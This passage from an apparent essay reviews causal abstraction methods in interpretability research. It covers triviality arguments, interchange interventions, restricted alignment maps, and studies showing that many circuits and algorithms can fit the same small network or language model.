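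Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, *p*₁ to *p*₄. If we define A as "*p*₁ or *p*₃" and B as "*p*₂ or *p*₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, and so it runs the program.

David Chalmers answered that implementation requires more structure. In his account, a computation's state has several components, and each component has to correspond to its own part of the physical system. The parts must also affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because our definition of A and B doesn't pick out separate parts or specify what would happen if one part were different while the others stayed the same.

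Causal abstraction makes similar demands, and interchange interventions test them. The constructed map meets the requirements that ruled out the rock, because it gives each variable its own coordinate, a researcher can change each coordinate separately, and every swap has the predicted effect. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument.

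### Implementing an algorithm and explaining a behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard respond by separating implementation from explanation, as they did for the translated circuit. They are inclined to accept even a very complicated map as sufficient for implementation, because it correctly predicts the effect of every change the algorithm describes.

They even see a positive side to the theorem. They compare it to results showing that successful behaviour implies a certain internal structure, such as Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. We can also read the proof as a method for controlling a network through whichever algorithm we prefer.

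This is consistent, but the control seems trivial to me. In the two-bit example, anyone who can build the map already knows which activations produce "true" and which produce "false". They could insert those activations directly and get any answer they wanted without mentioning an algorithm.

Accepting every map also makes it too easy to claim that a network represents something. Geiger, Harding and Icard list three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to get the property wrong. In the map from the proof, every coordinate carries information about the entire input, so the first condition doesn't rule anything out. Swaps seem to show that the network uses the information, but only because we chose where the inverse map sends the mixed points.

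Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that what is missing is prediction. We almost always want to use a small sample of a system's behaviour to predict what it will do elsewhere, including after more training, rather than explain a fixed list of answers from an unchanging system. Most tasks also have no complete list of examples. A benchmark for summarising text, for instance, doesn't cover everything that counts as summarising.

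They illustrate this with a child who solves the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. Suppose we explain the child's success by saying that the child checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows. If the child fails, we would conclude that the "match" variable covers only a limited range of things. The explanation is useful because it makes a risky prediction about cases we haven't seen.

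The map from the proof can't support predictions like this. It has a separate entry for every input and every mixed point, so what we learn from some of them doesn't carry over to the rest. A map that uses the network's own encoding is more likely to support them, because the network will encode new inputs the same way. This is a reason to start with linear maps, since later layers can easily extract linearly encoded information. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that some systems will need more complex maps, and that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks.

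They also write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the maps that the theorem guarantees. This is true for the "first object" algorithm for hierarchical equality, but the networks did learn the maps for the other hierarchical equality algorithms and for the indirect object identification algorithm. Researchers therefore can't assume that misleading maps will be too hard to learn.

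### Predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Sutter and colleagues also report an experiment that supports using prediction as a criterion. They trained a map for indirect object identification on sentences with one set of names, and IIA was low when they tested it on sentences with entirely different names. The map must have depended on the particular training names, whereas the algorithm applies to any two names.

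Their other scores also came from examples that the map hadn't seen in training, and many were nearly perfect. So holding back a random part of the data isn't enough. The test has to change something that shouldn't matter if the algorithm is the right description, such as the names, the wording or the answer format. The transfer tests on Alpaca's price-range task did this.

These tests check whether the map still works on new inputs. A more ambitious test is whether we can use the variables it finds to predict when the model itself will succeed. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in 2025 Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models, then used those variables to predict behaviour on task variants where other prediction methods could fail.

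In the price-range task, for example, the amounts could be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira instead of US dollars. The currency doesn't affect whether a number lies between two others, but an unfamiliar format might still cause a model to make mistakes. Roughly, models got the answer right when they processed the new input with an algorithm they already used for familiar ones.

This is a different kind of evidence from a high IIA. A map can fit its training swaps by computing the algorithm itself, but that gives it no obvious way to predict which unfamiliar questions the model will get wrong. The result also gives researchers a practical reason to look for causal variables, since it is often useful to know in advance when a model will fail. It doesn't show that only linear maps could make such predictions.

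### Ways to restrict the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues say this may be advisable if there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. The Pythia results and the two-bit example support this restriction. But a method that assumes a linear encoding can't establish whether a variable has one, and even linear maps can produce parasite features.

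Untrained controls detect alignment maps that perform the computation attributed to the network. They take little extra effort if the code for the main experiment already exists, and they would have immediately revealed this problem with the eight-layer map in Pythia. They are less effective against parasite features, because a random network may lack the learned directions that such a feature connects. The map would then fail on the random network, as it should, but still give a misleading result on the trained one.

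Another option is to penalise complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with powerful probes, and Sutter and colleagues list several of their solutions:

- Compare the probe with one trained on random labels.
- Report accuracy together with the probe's complexity, so that readers can see the trade-off.
- Measure how briefly the labels can be described with the probe's help, which favours simple patterns.
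- Train the probe without labels, so that it can't simply learn the answers.

The CausalGym benchmark has already applied the first of these to causal abstraction. For the second, researchers could report IIA for a series of increasingly flexible maps, on both the trained and the untrained network. In the largest Pythia model, the two networks' scores are indistinguishable with an eight-layer map but clearly different with a linear one. I think this gap at each level of flexibility is more informative than any single score. But we still can't use it to decide whether 99% with a two-layer map is better evidence than 90% with a rotation. Probing researchers never agreed on how to weigh a higher score against a more flexible map, and Sutter and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem.

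### Fixing the map in advance

Researchers can also avoid the problem by not learning a map at all. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, takes this route, with a method that simplifies a network by removing some of its neurons:

1. Choose which neurons in a layer to keep.
2. Replace each of the others with a constant, such as its average activation, or with a weighted sum of the neurons that remain.
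3. Build the replacements into the next layer. If a neuron has an average activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, for example, remove it and add 6 to the next neuron's constant term.
4. Swap the values of remaining neurons between inputs, in both the original and the smaller network, and check whether the two give the same answer.

The smaller network is the high-level model. Each of its neurons corresponds to the same neuron in the original network, so there is no flexible map that could learn the answers.

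The choice of neurons matters. Asiaee's preferred score for choosing them multiplies the variance of a neuron's activation by the squared length of its outgoing weights to estimate how much replacing the neuron would disturb the output. The table shows the IIA for a 256-neuron layer in a network that sorts images into ten classes.

| Neurons kept | Chosen by estimated effect on output | Chosen by variance alone | Chosen at random |
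|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.8% | 85.0% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 53.8% |
| 25% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 37.8% |

The difference between the first two methods is small and not statistically significant in individual comparisons at 75% and 50%. The main evidence for the first method, Asiaee's score, comes from a different test. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes exactly the same function, but the neuron's variance becomes 100 times as large. Selecting neurons by variance alone may therefore give a different result. After random rescalings of this kind, the neurons selected by variance overlapped with the original selection about as much as two random selections would, while Asiaee's score gave exactly the same selection every time. So even with a fixed map, the selection of units can depend on arbitrary details such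 as how the network's weights are scaled.

Asiaee also proves a lower bound on IIA. Let *D* be the average squared change in the network's raw scores for the possible answers, comparing the smaller network with the original after the same swap. If the top answer always leads the next one by at least γ, then

IIA ≥ 1 − 4*D* / γ²

The answer can change only if some score moves by at least half of the lead, and the average squared change, *D*, limits how often this can happen. If the lead is always at least 4 and *D* is 0.4, IIA must be at least 90%. In real networks, the top two scores are nearly equal on some inputs, so the general version of the bound also subtracts the share of cases with a small lead.

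With a fixed map, a high IIA can't come from the map having learned the task. But the method tests something narrower than DAS does. It shows which neurons a network can do without, and its high-level model is a smaller copy of the network rather than a proposed algorithm. A researcher who has reduced 256 neurons to 128 still doesn't know what any of them represent. Using single neurons as the units also brings back the problem of variables spread over many neurons.

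## Whether a network has one correct description

If any alignment map is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task fits the network. Restricting the map rules out many of these matches, but several algorithms may still fit the same network, and one algorithm may fit several places in it. An algorithm may also fit the network on some inputs but not on others.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

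In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes, borrowing a term statisticians use when data can determine a model's parameters. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively so that they could count every explanation that passed.

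Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways:

- Location first: list every possible circuit, keep those that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and then try to label each neuron in them as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or".
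- Algorithm first: write down a formula for XOR, and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%.

The location-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas, and both fit, in 159 ways altogether. Neither search rotated the activations, so the problem doesn't depend on a learned map.

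I think the figure of 45,543 exaggerates the problem. The paper's list of labellings for one circuit in a second XOR network shows where such large numbers come from. One neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one is 1, and least active when both are 1. It computes "neither input is 1" if the cutoff between "off" and "on" is high, and "not both inputs are 1" if the cutoff is low. The search counts these two readings as different explanations.

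Some labellings differ even less. Two of them differ only in the output's label, which is "not *P*" in one and "*Q* and not *P*" in the other. These disagree only when *P* and *Q* are both 0, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could produce that combination by copying *P* from another input, and so tell the two labellings apart, but the location-first search doesn't make such swaps.

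The results of the algorithm-first search matter more for causal abstraction. In the second network, 4 of 56 formulas fit. All four compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the results. They differ in whether they store a value or its opposite, and two include a redundant step. I would count them as one idea rather than four algorithms. The ambiguity about where the network stores these values is more serious, since each formula fit in two or four ways.

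As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the location-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one algorithm-first match. Training a network on several logic gates at once lowered the counts, probably because it left fewer spare neurons, but this effect levelled off at about four gates.

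### How far this carries over to language models

Researchers can't search a language model exhaustively, but they can look for counterexamples. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in GPT-2 on indirect object identification, a name-completion task. They trained a search to find a small set of connections that solves the task with all the others set to zero, then repeated it with a penalty for reusing connections. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, got every answer right but shared only 96 connections. Across 20 runs, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in every circuit.

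Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no essential core, but their results seem more mixed to me. The circuits share 11 connections, while twenty unrelated circuits of this size would almost certainly share none. Those 11 connections alone solve the task with over 90% accuracy, and just three connections reach 86.7%. When the researchers banned those three, the search no longer found a good circuit for the whole task and succeeded only when they treated the two possible name orders as separate tasks.

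Different circuits can implement the same algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. Some circuits came from inputs with common tokens and others from inputs with rare ones. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one kind of token also worked on the other kind, and internal states could be swapped between the two kinds of input. As a check, the researchers trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

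Smaller units can be interchangeable too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studies two-step questions in three small language models. One question leads from *The Lion King* to Simba, and from Simba to the right answer, Scar. Replacing the activations of 12 chosen neurons with their values from a question about the film's main character often changed the answer to "Simba".

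Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In some of the cases where the full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do the same. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model was less confident (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was more confident), although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. A small effect is enough to change the answer when the model's confidence is low, so two subsets can both succeed without each containing a full copy of "Simba".

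A circuit may not be specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. Removing the attention heads and MLPs in a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing those in another task's circuit, because the circuits shared most of their components. But circuits made of individual neurons overlapped only between closely related tasks.

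The result about locations therefore carries over to language models reasonably well. The result about algorithms is much less certain, because none of these studies counts how many algorithms fit. Tests with rotations have also rejected some plausible rivals, such as the midpoint algorithm for Alpaca's price-range task.

### Descriptions that hold for some inputs

An intermediate IIA doesn't show which inputs an algorithm describes well. Geiger and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by looking for groups of inputs in which every swap works, but a single failed swap keeps an input out of such a group.

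Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use different algorithms to describe a network on different inputs. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. In the first four layers they could swap each number separately, and by layer 11 only the total was left. In the layers between, no algorithm with a partial sum fit perfectly. A combined algorithm could, for example, add *x* and *y* first when *x* is at most 3, add *y* and *z* first when *x* is between 4 and 6, and add all three at once otherwise.

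The method builds such a combination from the results of the swaps:

1. Choose a minimum IIA, such as 95%.
2. For each algorithm, start with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often, and keep adding inputs for as long as the group meets the minimum.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest group, set those inputs aside, and repeat with the rest.
4. Assign any inputs left over to an algorithm that stores only the final answer.

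The last algorithm fits perfectly but explains nothing, so Pîslar and colleagues measure the strength of a combination by the share of inputs its other algorithms cover. A stricter minimum leaves more inputs unexplained.

They also tested the method on 64 logical expressions, such as "not ((not *X*) and *Y*)". When they required an IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at layer 10, while one combination covered 75% and another covered 88%. When they required at least 80%, the single algorithms already covered all the inputs. Some of the gain from combining algorithms may come from sorting inputs after seeing which swaps worked. The scores also count only swaps within a group, so they don't test swaps between inputs that supposedly use different algorithms.

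*Bucketing the Good Apples* adds a test on new inputs. Li and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Find a promising alignment, for example with DAS.
3. Connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions, and look for large groups, or buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

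In their logic task ("*A* and *B*, or *C*"), the buckets separated inputs by whether *A* and *B* were both true, which suggested a missing variable, "*A* and *B*". DAS found a nearly perfect match for it, and repeating the procedure at an earlier, weaker match revealed *A* as a separate variable. The researchers thus recovered the whole algorithm starting from only the final answer. They also ruled out an equivalent algorithm that checks "*A* or *C*" and "*B* or *C*" and then requires both.

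The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct and texts with ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer". Under the proposed algorithm, the model answers a question about one statement by storing that statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the input pairs were connected. The good bucket contained mostly questions about the first three statements or the last one. Sorting new inputs by this rule gave an IIA of 90% within the good bucket, and a classifier using sparse autoencoder features reached 98%. *Mixing Mechanisms* had already found by hand that position works best near the ends of the list, but here the swap results showed the pattern directly.

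A high score within a bucket can also be uninformative. Li and colleagues trained multi-task DAS to find a subspace for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. The subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score high. The buckets explain the low overall score, but they don't show that the subspace works for English and Spanish. A bucket should count as a success only if it includes swaps that are supposed to change the answer. The bucket for statement positions meets this condition, since its inputs contain questions about different positions.

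### Deciding when two descriptions are the same

Some apparently rival descriptions of a network may be the same description in different coordinates. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) study this in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* for concepts that each occupy a block of several coordinates. Some representation learning methods guarantee block identifiability, which means they recover each block as a whole but leave the coordinates inside it undetermined. Two training runs can therefore produce different coordinates for the same concept.

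Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks if and only if it re-encodes each block separately, though it may also move coordinates to new positions. The alignment has to be updated to match.

A small example shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. Take two bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each in its own block, and replace them with

- *y*₁ = 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and otherwise 0
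- *y*₂ = *x*₂

The new coordinates keep all the information, but setting *x*₁ to 0 now means making *y*₁ equal to *y*₂, so the value to write is 0 in some states and 1 in others. Reading *x*₁ also takes both new coordinates, so the two bits no longer have separate groups of coordinates.

This fits DAS, which identifies a subspace but not the axes within it. If two runs of DAS find different subspaces, the theorem can't determine which is right, because it takes the blocks and an exact abstraction as given. The paper's experiment is also very controlled. The researchers transferred edits between small autoencoders (networks that compress data and rebuild it) trained separately on synthetic data. They excluded six networks that rebuilt the data poorly, and the edits worked in all four that remained.

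Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to judge whether two networks share an algorithm without saying what it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called Congruity, approximates this:

1. Make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task.
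2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant or to the other network.

If the two networks share an algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time. The score is 1 in that case and 0 if a network is always closer to its own variant. If a network is closer to its own variant in 15 of 20 comparisons, the score is 0.5.

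Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built six versions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. The average score was 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name-completion task, the average was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This matches earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

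The handmade transformers are the better evidence, because their algorithms are known. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data and architecture, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. The test also depends partly on earlier interpretation, because Sun and Toneva made the language model variants by changing components outside the circuits that other researchers had found, and those circuits may not be unique.

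### A defect or a normal part of explanation

One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to treat non-uniqueness as a defect in the criteria. If two explanations disagree about which steps lead to an answer, it is hard to accept both as accounts of how the network works. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and it would be strange to dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states, with interventions to justify each part left out. Another option is to require it to pass several different kinds of test.

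The other response is that scientists often use more than one description of the same thing. Classical mechanics has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation only has to serve its purpose, such as predicting a model's behaviour or controlling it. Descriptions at different levels of detail, such as the two boundary algorithms for Alpaca, also don't conflict. But this response doesn't account for the results from the tiny networks, because Méloux and colleagues kept the purpose and the kind of explanation fixed.

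I think the right response to rival descriptions depends on how they differ. If they differ only in labels or in the coordinates within a block, researchers don't need to choose between them. If they predict different results for some swap, researchers should run that swap. Two descriptions that make the same predictions for every swap tried so far may still differ in how well they predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

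Disagreements about location don't matter to someone who only wants to predict an answer, since any location that works will do. They do matter for removing a dangerous behaviour, which requires finding all such locations. In GPT-2, for example, deleting any one of the three connections that solve most of the name-completion task by themselves leaves the full model's accuracy at 99.8% or higher.
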